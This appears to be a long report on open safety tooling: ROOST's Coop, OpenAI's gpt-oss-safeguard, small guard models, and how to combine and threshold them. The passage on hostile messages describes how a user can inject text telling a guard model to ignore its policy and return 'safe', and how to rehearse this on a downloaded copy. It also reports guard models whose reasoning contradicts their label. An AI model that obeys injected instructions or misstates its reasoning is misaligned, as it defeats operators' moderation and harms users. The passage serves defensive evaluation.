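An unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that Coop cut its costs by about 95%, but ROOST has described those costs in two ways. In June it called them "annual safety tooling costs", but in November it called them the safety team's costs. A company that spends $200,000 a year on safety tools and $800,000 on safety staff would save $190,000 under the June wording, or 19% of the total. Under the November wording it would save $950,000, which it could hardly do without dismissing most of the team.

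The June version is much more believable, because self-hosting replaces a supplier's fee with a server bill. But the figure is a customer's estimate, and the product's maker published it without naming the customer or explaining the method. It may not account for the engineers who now keep Coop running. Companies that tried Coop and gave up are also unlikely to appear in ROOST's announcements.

Notion is somewhat better evidence, since it could afford alternatives but kept using the software after Coop changed hands. Bluesky is a more doubtful example. The podcast's notes list it among Coop's users, but Garnett said in the interview that Bluesky's moderators use Ozone.

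The testimony makes it likely that small and large organisations can run Coop, and that it can be cheap. It gives little evidence of whether they find more abuse or make fewer mistakes with it. A platform could begin to answer that by publishing how many of its reports NCMEC could act on. A rise in reports would not be enough, because better tools increase reporting even when the amount of abuse stays the same.

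### The Portnoff study

In Paris on November 10, 2026, ROOST announced a study of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow. ROOST will look for gaps in how accurately the tools detect abuse and plans to turn the findings into a practical guide for organisations that have to evaluate such tools.

OpenAI's model card calls for this kind of shared, independent testing. A buyer can't compare OpenAI's 61.3% with a figure for Google's classifier or for Safer, a product from the child-safety organisation Thorn. Even if every supplier published its recall, the figures would be hard to compare because each supplier would have used different images and a different definition of abuse. A classifier trained on Britain's police database may behave quite differently from one trained on NCMEC's cases.

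A useful test would run every tool on the same images and report the results by age and racial group, along with the false-positive rate on ordinary family photographs. Access will be the hard part because Portnoff can't publish the test images for others to check, so readers will have to trust the people who held them.

ROOST calls the research independent. It is separate from any one supplier's marketing, but Google and OpenAI both fund ROOST and make tools that belong in the comparison. The study would be more convincing if ROOST published the test plan before the results and promised to name every product, including those that perform badly.

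### Who keeps Coop running

ROOST could abandon Coop, a common fear about open tools, but it has paid staff. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists a head of product, a product manager and a community manager, among others. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews, but that count includes anyone who reported a single bug, so it doesn't show how many could take over the project. A better sign of continued support is that ROOST released version 1.0.1, which fixed newly found problems, within days of 1.0.

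Coop's funding is less certain. ROOST's initial $28.5 million was meant to last until early 2029. Coop brings in no licence fees, so ROOST will need new donations or other income after that. If Coop were abandoned, a platform that relies on it to report crimes would have a serious problem.

Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox are among ROOST's founding funders and have their own interests. The two classifiers for new CSAM that ROOST promotes with Coop come from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI requires users of its classifier to have a review and reporting system, and its guidance for developers recommends Coop, which ROOST advertises as the only free tool that provides both review and reporting. Three of ROOST's leaders, including its president, used to work at Google.

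Most of this has an innocent explanation. The two companies offer their classifiers free, while rival products can be expensive, and people with experience of large safety systems have often worked at large companies. Nothing ROOST has published shows a funder dictating a feature. The more realistic danger is that ROOST gradually becomes reluctant to criticise its donors, or that small platforms come to depend on the donors' services because those are the easiest to connect. The blank model cards and the article about OpenAI's racial gap are evidence against such reluctance, though neither did OpenAI much harm.

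ROOST added Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, to its board of directors in 2026. A technical design committee advises on the tools. Anyone can join the Coop working group, which meets every two weeks, or read its plans and discussions. When contributors offered code that would let AI agents work through Coop, ROOST opened a public debate about whether the code belonged in the main project. Public meetings make it harder for a funder to change the software unnoticed, but they give outsiders much less say over the budget, where a large donor has the most influence.

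On November 9, 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry, which governments and UN agencies use to find open technology. Coop was the first trust and safety tool in the registry. The alliance checked its licence, ownership, documentation, privacy and independence from any one platform, among other things. The listing is useful assurance for a public body that wants to adopt Coop, but the standard doesn't measure how well Coop's detectors work or guarantee that ROOST will have money in 2029.

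The strongest protection is the right to copy the code. If ROOST closed, or made a change users disliked, another group could take the latest version and develop it separately. Existing installations would keep working in the meantime but would slowly fall behind on security fixes. The new group would have to find its own engineers and donors, and each platform would still need permission from OpenAI or Google to use their classifiers.

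## gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies the operator's own policy

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model for text that it had prepared with ROOST over several months. Operators write the rules the model applies. They can also download and keep it, unlike the classifiers that Coop uses to find new abuse images, which stay on their owners' servers.

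### From labelled examples to written rules

To build an ordinary safety classifier, a company writes a policy and has people label thousands of messages as safe or unsafe under it. The classifier is trained on these labeled messages and learns what the unsafe ones have in common. It has to infer the rules this way because, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the training doesn't include the policy itself.

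Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but its rules are hard to change. If the gaming platform decides to let friends swap gift cards, its staff have to relabel old examples, collect new ones and retrain the classifier. A platform that uses another company's classifier also takes on that company's categories. Giving the classifier written rules may not help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave Bluesky's full policy to Llama Guard, Meta's fixed-category guard model, and it still did badly on Bluesky posts.

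In a bring-your-own-policy design, the operator sends the model the rules along with each piece of content, and the model returns a label and its written reasoning. If the operator edits a rule, the model applies the new version to the next message. OpenAI first built an internal model of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding labels that matched the judgements of human experts.

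OpenAI recommends the approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle cases that small classifiers get wrong, and for operators who have too few examples to train on. It suits work where a good explanation matters more than a quick answer.

### One message under a sample policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which ROOST helped to write, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and examples close to the line. A short one for the gaming platform might read:

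> Instructions: Decide whether the message breaks this policy. Return 1 if it does or 0 if it doesn't, along with the deciding rule and a one-sentence explanation.
>
> Definition: A scam page offers a gift card and asks for a password or bank details.
>
> Allowed: G1, talking about gift cards or giving one to a friend. G2, warning other players about a scam.
>
> Not allowed: G3, offering a gift card in return for a password or bank details. G4, posting a working link to a scam page, for any reason. G4 overrides G2.
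>
> Examples: "Someone offered me a free card, don't fall for it" is 0 under G2. "Free £50 card, just log in with your mum's bank" is 1 under G3.

A player then posts a link with the comment "Don't click this, it offered my brother a gift card and asked for our mum's bank login." The player isn't offering anyone a gift card, so G3 does not apply. The message is a warning, which G2 allows, but it contains a working link to a scam page. G4 forbids such links and overrides G2. The correct output is 1, G4, and an explanation such as "This is a warning, but it includes a working scam link." The platform can remove the link without punishing the player.

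Without the sentence about overriding, either label would be defensible. The guide advises authors to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, to avoid words like "usually", and to send unclear cases to a person. Operators can also set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At higher settings, the model takes longer but examines the rules more closely.

Early testing suggested that the model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), or roughly 300 to 450 English words. It can still give reasonable output at about 10,000 tokens. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's, which would come to about 35,000 tokens. A large platform like Meta would have to split its policy and choose which part to apply to each message.

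Even the guide's sample spam policy has a gap. In unclear cases the model is supposed to lower the severity by one level, but the levels are SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, so an unclear SP2 message would drop to SP1, which doesn't exist. A human moderator would probably choose SP0, but a program that accepts only the four labels might fail.

Developers who don't want to write a policy from scratch can use OpenAI's teen-safety policies. Blasting News' *OpenAI lancia strumenti open source per la sicurezza AI dei giovani* (2026) gives their release date as March 24, 2026. They cover six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. The policy on dangerous activities allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not the same question with "to try the challenge" added. ROOST supplies tools without rules, and these policies partly fill that gap. Developers who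 adopt them unchanged are again relying on OpenAI's judgement, though they can edit any line they disagree with.

### Sizes, hardware and licence

The larger version, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's model card. The smaller one, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, has about 21 billion and fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, as TechInformed reported, so a good gaming computer can run it.

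The larger model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, the ones used to compute any given token, and the smaller model has 3.6 billion. Both models therefore run faster than their full size suggests, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

Both models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general open-weight models. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets a company change them and build them into a commercial product. "Open-weight" describes the release more accurately than "open source", the term ROOST's chief technology officer used, because OpenAI did not publish the expert judgements behind the training. OpenAI relied on its earlier worst-case study of gpt-oss to judge the release safe, because it added no biological or cybersecurity data in the fine-tuning.

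### How OpenAI tested it

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports one internal test and two on public datasets. In the internal test, each model had to label a text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

| Model | Weights | Internal test: right under every policy | 2022 moderation set: F1 | ToxicChat: F1 |
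| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Reasoner | Closed | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Closed | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scoring behind the 46.3% is strict, because a model must label a text correctly under every policy to get credit. If there are five policies and its mistakes are independent, a model that is right 86% of the time on each policy gets all five right in only about 47% of cases (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). Under the same assumptions, Safety Reasoner's 52.2% corresponds to about 88% per policy, and the base model's 32.5% to about 80%. Safety Reasoner's lead over the larger released model is then about two points per policy, compared with almost six points on the original score.

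The figure of five policies is hypothetical, since OpenAI does not give the real number. Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If a confusing text tends to cause errors under several policies at once, the accuracy on each policy is lower than this calculation suggests.

Even if the model were 86% accurate, an operator would know little about how many scams it missed or how many players it wrongly flagged. If one text in seven broke a given policy, a model that never flagged anything would also be right about 86% of the time. OpenAI reports neither precision nor recall for the internal test, so an operator has to measure both on its own messages.

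Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points on the internal test, but by only about 2.5 points on each public dataset. On the 2022 moderation set, which OpenAI published, the models applied OpenAI's own policies, one of them adapted to later changes. The difference between the larger model and Safety Reasoner on this set is not statistically significant. For ToxicChat, which consists of questions that people put to an open-source chatbot, OpenAI wrote a short policy by hand. Both released models scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking on this test, although gpt-5-thinking is a much more general model.

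The smaller model's results are the most useful for a small platform. It scores 2.7 points below the larger model on the internal test and equals or slightly beats it on the public datasets. On this evidence, few operators would have a good reason to start with the larger model on an H100.

An outside test suggests that the way rules interact matters more than model size. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly which rules a conversation broke. The larger safeguard model succeeded in 38.6% of cases when the rules were separate, but in only 2.0% when some rules had exceptions or depended on others, as G2 depends on G4 in the sample policy. Success on these interacting rules rose to 42.3% when the researchers organised the relevant rules in advance and asked about one at a time. These policies averaged 29 rules, so this method takes about 29 calls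 to the model instead of one. Operators are better off keeping each policy short and spelling out any exceptions.

### Cost, speed and hostile messages

OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform with a large archive of past decisions on spam may do better to train its own classifier. OpenAI also says the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power. In some launches, the company used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

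Writing out the reasoning accounts for much of the time a decision takes. *RealGuard* (2026) describes guard models that reason internally instead and make routine decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds. That is about 13 to 16 times faster than GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes its reasoning first and so needs roughly a third to nine tenths of a second. gpt-oss-safeguard was not part of the comparison, but it also has to write out its reasoning.

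A half-second delay hardly matters for a complaint in a review queue, but adding it to every event at Bluesky would be a serious burden. The guide recommends that Osprey call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous cases. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers before Safety Reasoner and sometimes shows an answer before the slower check finishes. Policy staff can avoid the problem by running a draft rule on last month's messages overnight to see what it would have caught.

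The model handles only text. It could read the gift-card scammer's message, but not the picture that came with it. OpenAI's language tests used translated exam questions instead of moderation cases, so they are of limited use to operators. At high reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, so a Nigerian platform would have good reason to test it before relying on it.

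A less obvious weakness is that people can manipulate the model through their messages. In one of OpenAI's tests, the operator's instructions forbade the model from saying "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user's message tried to get the model to say it anyway. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models they came from.

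I think OpenAI underrates this problem when it calls it less important for gpt-oss-safeguard because users are not supposed to chat with the model. Every message the model checks comes from a user and enters through the same slot as a chat message. The gift-card scammer could add a line telling the model to ignore the policy and answer 0, and could practise on a downloaded copy until it worked. The model may resist such messages better in moderation than in this artificial test, but an operator should include them in its own trials.

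### The written reasoning as an audit trail

A traditional classifier might give the player's warning only a score, such as 0.83. gpt-oss-safeguard writes its raw reasoning before the label, and the operator can also ask for a short rationale and rule numbers in the final output. If an operator connects the model to Osprey, the log can include the Osprey rule that called the model, the category the model returned and its rationale. A moderator who sees G4 beside the flagged warning can check the decision in seconds.

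The explanations may still be wrong. OpenAI warns that the raw reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not match the operator's policy. OpenAI did not train this text directly because it wants developers to see how the model works through a policy. Training might have made the explanations tidier without making them more accurate.

The label can also contradict the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that some guard models identified a danger in their reasoning and then labelled the content safe, while others gave reasons for allowing content and then labelled it unsafe. In the gift-card case, the first error would leave the scam link up even though the log contained a good argument for removing it. F1 scores were also lower on messages with less consistent reasoning. The paper did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, so how often it makes these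 errors is unknown.

Software can catch the most obvious contradictions, such as a label of 1 that cites G2, a rule about allowed content. It is harder to tell whether a plausible explanation influenced the label. One check is to delete the cited rule and run the message again. If the player's warning still gets a 1 without G4, G4 was probably not the real reason.

An explanation also does not give a banned user anyone to appeal to. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that language models cannot take responsibility for decisions and should only assist human moderators. They also worry that volunteer communities would lose the knowledge their moderators gain by applying rules, and would start writing rules for the machine instead of for members.

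Their objection that an operator's rules sit below those of the company that supplies the model is weaker here. An operator that hosts gpt-oss-safeguard itself writes the top layer of instructions, although the habits OpenAI trained into the weights remain. Their point about appeals still applies. The model's reasoning is useful for finding a badly worded rule or speeding up a moderator's review, but when someone appeals a ban, a person should reread the message.

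### The better version stayed closed

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the release as "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack" and as a chance to study a model used in important products. OpenAI more carefully calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of an approach it developed internally. The model in its products is Safety Reasoner, whose uses include checking the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video model, Sora 2.

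Operators can tolerate the difference in quality because it is small on the public datasets. The gap is larger on the internal test, perhaps partly because Safety Reasoner's training closely fits OpenAI's own policies, which a dating app would not use.

The closed version matters more to outsiders who want to check OpenAI's moderation. A researcher who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard and finds that it wrongly flags a particular dialect can't conclude that ChatGPT does the same. The release gives the public a useful tool and shows OpenAI's method, but it doesn't let outsiders audit OpenAI's own moderation.

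OpenAI does not explain in its launch documents why it kept Safety Reasoner private. It may have wanted to stop attackers from practising against the model that guards its own products. Smaller platforms that adopt gpt-oss-safeguard accept the risk that attackers will practise against it, in return for a model that nobody can withdraw.

### No successor so far

OpenAI called gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview and promised to keep improving it with ROOST's model community. More than a year later, OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor. Its *Release* page lists several new general models between July and early November 2026 but no new open safety model. OpenAI announced an image classifier on November 16, but it does a different job from gpt-oss-safeguard.

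General models have since improved. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 35.3% of cases with exceptions and dependencies, compared with 2.0% for the larger safeguard model. The 2025 result in which a small open model beat gpt-5-thinking is therefore a poor guide for operators choosing a model now. Safety Reasoner may have improved too, but OpenAI has not published a newer comparison between it and the released weights.

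Operators can improve their copies without waiting for OpenAI. They can rewrite their policies immediately, and the licence lets them retrain the model on their own moderators' decisions. Retraining requires labelled examples, though, and many small platforms chose this design to avoid collecting them.

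## Small open safety models and how to combine them

On the day OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST opened the ROOST Model Community, where developers share open safety models and exchange advice on using them. By October 2026, ROOST had announced seven more models in the community, most of them much smaller than OpenAI's. Each covers only part of a platform's safety work, so platforms often need to run two or three together.

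The community also shares "policy packs", ready-written rules for models that accept the operator's own policy. ROOST's list includes OpenAI's teen-safety policies and the Christchurch Call Foundation's policy on terrorist content. The packs differ in structure, so an operator may have to rewrite one to suit its model.

### What each model reads and returns

| Model | Reads | Returns | Parameters | Licence |
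| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPE-B-A4B (Zentropi) | Text and a written policy | 0 or 1 | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion active | Apache 2.0 |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | Text or an image, and one yes-or-no question | A score from 0 to 1 | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| PolicyLM-1.7B (Musubi) | Text and a policy with several categories | A score from 0 to 1 for each category | 1.7 billion | Not named in the launch post |
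| Suicide Prevention Guardrail (Mila) | A chatbot's answer | Whether it encourages or assists suicide | Few enough for an ordinary processor | Apache 2.0 |
| PII Classifier (Roblox) | Chat text | Whether someone asks for or gives personal information | Not given in the launch post | Open source |
| Voice safety classifier v3 (Roblox) | Audio clips of up to 15 seconds | Eight scores, one per type of violation | 0.3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
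| Sentinel (Roblox) | A user's recent messages | Patterns for an investigator to check | Not given in the launch post | Open source |

CoPE, Shieldstral and PolicyLM apply rules that the operator writes. The other four look for fixed kinds of harm, which they can often find better than a general model. For example, a filter that searches for addresses and phone numbers would miss a stranger asking a child "What school do you go to?", because the message contains no personal data. ROOST explains that Roblox's personal-information classifier has a separate label for such requests. In a test on Roblox's internal data, the classifier had an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 31.9% for Shieldstral. Roblox's definition of personal information favoured its classifier in that test, but the classifier also led by 14 and 43 points on two datasets from other developers.

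Sentinel detects harms such as grooming, where no single message may justify action. It compares a user's recent messages with examples of harmless messages and of messages that moderators removed for endangering children, then adds up the weak signals. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*, early detection by Sentinel accounted for nearly 70% of the child-endangerment cases that Roblox detected in the year to August 7, 2026. This figure excludes cases that Roblox missed. A new platform would struggle to match the result because each operator has to supply examples from its own service.

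Mila's guardrail reads only the chatbot's answers, one at a time. It had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, according to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*. On a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded answers, it missed roughly one dangerous answer in nine (a recall of about 0.89). The second result is a better guide to real conversations, though Mila still has to test the guardrail on real chatbot output.

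### How CoPE learned to follow a policy

A model trained under one policy may keep applying it when given a new one, as Llama Guard's poor results with Bluesky's policy suggested. The operator may not notice, because the model will still classify most messages correctly.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training the model on the same messages under policies that contradict each other. For example, the correct label for "Free gift card, ask me how" is 1 under a policy that bans all gift-card offers, but 0 under a policy that bans only requests for passwords or bank details. A model that ignores the policy can't get both right.

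The method works only if each policy is unambiguous. To find unclear wording, the researchers wrote a policy and asked Claude 3 Opus, a language model, to rephrase it without changing the meaning. They then used SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, to label the same messages under both versions. Where the labels differed, a person chose the better one, and the team clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. People had to read only the disagreements, which saved a lot of work, but they would not see a mistake that GPT-4 made under both wordings.

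The team did this for seven subjects, including harassment, self-harm and drug sales. They wrote a moderate policy for each subject and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which produced 15 to 25 policies per subject. They used the results to fine-tune Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to answer with a single 0 or 1.

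| Test | CoPE: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, internal set | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, Ethos (an outside dataset) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

On the internal hate-speech set, GPT-4o flagged less content than CoPE. Only 3% of its flags were wrong, compared with 11% of CoPE's, but it missed 22% of the hate speech, while CoPE missed 7%. CoPE was weakest on harassment, where almost a third of its flags were wrong.

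The internal tests favour CoPE because their labels came from the same process as its training data. Ethos is a fairer test, and CoPE's advantage there is much smaller. CoPE beat Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories, by 17 points on the internal hate-speech set but by only one point on Ethos. The paper therefore shows that CoPE applies Zentropi's style of policy well, but gives much less evidence that it would follow a policy written by someone else. A direct test would give the model the same message under two conflicting policies and count how often both labels were right. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark for this existed.

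Mistral used a similar idea to train *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), pairing the same text with a question it matched and a question about a closely related harm. For example, a threat to burn down a house should get "yes" for violence and "no" for kidnapping. Adding these pairs raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on categories the model had not seen in training. Language models generated most of this test, so it doesn't show how well Shieldstral handles a real platform's rules, but it is good evidence that the pairs help.

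Zentropi released a second version of CoPE in May 2026. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reports an average F1 of 0.81 for the new model, compared with 0.80 for the first version on the same test. The new model accepts much longer policies, but its precision on sexual content fell from 98% to 69%. Zentropi recommends adjusting the policy against labelled examples to fix this, so operators who upgrade may have to rewrite rules that worked before.

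Chakrabarti and colleagues worried that governments could use CoPE for censorship, and released the first version under an OpenRAIL licence, a type that can forbid particular uses. The second version has the Apache 2.0 licence, and Zentropi discourages but does not forbid using it for surveillance.

### Why a score is faster than an explanation

A language model can read a policy and a message in one pass through its network, but it needs another pass for each token it writes. gpt-oss-safeguard may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before its label. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) explains that a decision model returns scores for a fixed set of answers without writing any tokens.

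Shieldstral, for instance, reads a question and a message, then calculates how strongly "yes" and "no" fit as the next token. It turns these two numbers into a score:

score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 0, the score is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. A score above 0.5 normally counts as a violation.

Shieldstral answers one question per pass. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on Bluesky's policy, which they had divided into ten labels, so they had to call it ten times for each post. PolicyLM can score several categories in one pass. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes how an earlier version did this. The software put a marker before each category's name, and the model produced a separate probability at each marker.

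Guard models take much longer when they write more than a short label. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) timed several of them on four Nvidia A100 chips. Llama Guard 3, which writes only a short label, took 0.83 seconds per check. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard took 8.1 seconds at low reasoning effort and 63 seconds at high effort, where its average F1 was also lower. Wikimedia got answers from the same model in about one second, using short requests on a single AMD chip. The model produced about 100 tokens a second in Wikimedia's test and 25 in *ADAGUARD*'s, so operators should time a model on their own machines before choosing it.

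Decision models give no reasons, and the smallest may not follow the details of a policy. Baseten warns that PolicyLM-1B bases its decisions mostly on the message, so changing one clause of the policy may not change the result. It might therefore fail to apply rule G4 of the gift-card policy, which forbids scam links even in warnings. PolicyLM-1.7B may do better, but its launch post reports no test of this. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak reports that ROOST found Shieldstral works better with detailed policies than with short ones.

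### Why most flags can be wrong

Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages and Sharper Detection* (2026) reports 61% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The table applies these figures to 100,000 clips at two assumed violation rates.

| | 1% of clips break the rules | 0.1% of clips break the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clips that break the rules | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (61%) | 610 | 61 |
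| Harmless clips | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Wrong flags (1%) | 990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 6% |

Most flags are wrong in both cases because harmless clips far outnumber the rest. For half the flags to be right at the lower rate, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06% with no loss of recall. Raising the threshold lowers recall as well as the false-positive rate.

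A harmless player who talks for 25 minutes produces 100 clips of 15 seconds each. If the errors are independent, the player has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. A mistaken warning on the screen does much less damage than a mistaken ban. Roblox says abuse reports in the United States fell by more than half per hour of speech after it launched the first version with notifications, though it doesn't describe a control group.

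The model card's figures appear more encouraging. For English, Roblox reports 67.9% recall and 68.5% precision at the same false-positive rate. These figures imply that about 3% of the English test clips broke the rules, while the Polish precision of 94.9% implies that about 20% of the Polish clips did. Recall ranges from 29.5% in Czech to 75.2% in Polish, so a platform with mostly Czech users would miss about seven in ten violations.

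### A cascade for a million messages a day

An operator can combine two models in a cascade, where a small model checks every message and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate model. Suppose a small company's chatbot handles a million messages a day, including its own answers, and 5,000 of them break the policy. The small model takes 0.05 seconds per message, the large one takes the one second that Wikimedia measured, and a graphics chip rents for $2 an hour. All these figures except Wikimedia's are assumptions.

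If the company ran the large model on every message, it would need 278 hours of computing a day, which would keep almost 12 chips busy and cost $576. In a cascade, the cost depends on the score at which the small model passes a message to the large one. The table assumes that the large model catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
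| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model: recall | 90% | 97% |
| Small model: false-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Messages passed to the large model | 54,250 | 154,100 |
| Harmful messages caught in the end | 4,050 (81%) | 4,365 (87%) |
| Harmless messages flagged in the end | 2,488 | 7,463 |
| Chips needed | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per day | $96 | $144 |

With the higher threshold, the small model misses 500 harmful messages, which never reach the large model. The system's recall therefore can't exceed 90%, even if the large model is perfect. The small model needs a threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful messages, even if many of its flags are wrong. The lower threshold catches 315 more harmful messages a day for another $48, but wrongly flags 4,975 more harmless ones.

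With the higher threshold, about 95% of messages wait 0.05 seconds and the rest wait just over a second, though waits would be longer on evenings with heavy traffic. The small model's chip is already busy 58% of the time, so it would fall behind if traffic doubled, unless it processed several messages at once. Using Shieldstral to check ten separate rules would multiply the first stage's work by ten and require six chips instead of one. The company could instead ask one broad question first, or use PolicyLM.

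The large model's assumed 5% false-positive rate is probably too low, because the harmless messages it receives are the ones that already looked suspicious. Mozilla's reference page *gpt-oss-safeguard* reports false-positive rates for the smaller version of 10% on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts written to look dangerous. With the higher threshold, the share of final flags that are right would fall from 62% to 45% at the 10% rate and to 16% at the 44% rate.

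At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 6,538 final flags in the first column would take 54 hours a day, the work of about seven full-time moderators. A small developer would instead have to let the software withhold suspicious answers automatically and ask people to review complaints, a sample of the flags and anything that might lead to a ban or a police report. Zentropi advises against using CoPE for high-stakes decisions without human review.

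Specialist models should usually run alongside the cascade. The company could run Mila's guardrail on every answer and block the answer if either the guardrail or the cascade flags it. This catches more harm but also produces more false positives. Three independent models, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together flag about 3% of harmless messages. A cascade reduces false positives, because a message must fail both checks to be flagged.

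Some companies would do better with one model. A company whose chatbot gets 20,000 messages a day could run the large model on all of them in under six hours of computing, so a second model would save little and add work. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built a single model that reasons only about cases it predicts will be hard. This cut its average delay from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds, with about the same accuracy as when it always reasoned. A single model like this is easier to maintain than a cascade, but 7.5 seconds is still too slow for most chat.

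### Setting thresholds on real messages

ROOST and Musubi address these choices in *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, their guide for safety teams. Its criteria for choosing a model are accuracy on the operator's own policy, cost at the operator's scale, speed and how easily the operator can change the model's behaviour. The guide also covers cascades, thresholds and cases where a single model is enough. One example, for live chat, combines PolicyLM with Sentinel and Roblox's personal-information classifier. Musubi makes PolicyLM, so readers should compare that model with rivals before copying the design.

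To set a threshold, a team labels a sample of its own messages, runs the small model on them and picks the highest threshold that still catches enough of the harmful ones. It then checks whether the large model can handle all the messages that score above it. The team could also block messages with very high scores without waiting for the large model.

Collecting the sample is hard when harm is rare. If a test with 100 harmful messages shows 90% recall, the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. At the chatbot company's assumed rate of 0.5%, a team would have to label about 20,000 random messages to find those 100. Teams can add messages that users have reported, but these mostly contain harms that people already notice.

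Misses are even harder to find once the cascade is running. With the higher threshold, about one in 1,900 messages that the small model lets through is harmful. An employee who read 1,000 of them every day would find one roughly every two days. Running the large model overnight on a random sample would find more, but not the harmful messages that both models miss.

A threshold that works for one model may fail for another. Zentropi warns that the new version of CoPE is more confident than the old one, so operators have to set their thresholds again. PolicyLM-1B's default threshold for custom policies is 0.115, and an operator who used 0.5 instead would miss many violations.

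### Putting many models behind one interface

Guard models take input in different formats and return different kinds of answers, so replacing one can mean rewriting part of the application. Mozilla's open library any-guardrail avoids this by giving them a common interface. The application sends text to a "validate" function and gets back a standard result, with fields for whether the text passed, which categories it violated, a score and an explanation.

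The models still behave differently behind the interface. gpt-oss-safeguard returns a verdict but no score, so a cascade that depends on Shieldstral's scores would stop working if the operator replaced Shieldstral with gpt-oss-safeguard. If the library can't find a verdict in gpt-oss-safeguard's reply, it treats the text as unsafe. This is a sensible default for a children's chatbot, but it could block a lot of harmless messages if a badly written policy keeps the model from returning a clear verdict.

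Red Hat's asago project (AI Safety And Governance Orchestration) is meant to help with an earlier step, turning a company's written AI policies into working settings for existing safety tools, according to IT Brew's *Red Hat launches 'asago' open-source community*. A bank, for example, might have a rule against revealing customers' details but no one who knows which guard model to use or how to configure it. Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM Research are among the collaborators. IT Brew reports no results from the project, and an analyst it interviewed warned against assuming that any one of the industry's new safety projects is better than the others. A small developer can probably wait to adopt asago, since any-guardrail already handles the simpler job of calling the models.

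### The hardware and skills a small team needs

Most of these models need little hardware. A model stored at the usual precision takes about two gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, so PolicyLM-1.7B needs between three and four gigabytes and Shieldstral about six, plus some working memory. Both should fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Mila's guardrail runs on an ordinary processor, and so does Shieldstral if it has few messages to check. Wikimedia found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI stores in a compressed format, used 14.3 gigabytes.

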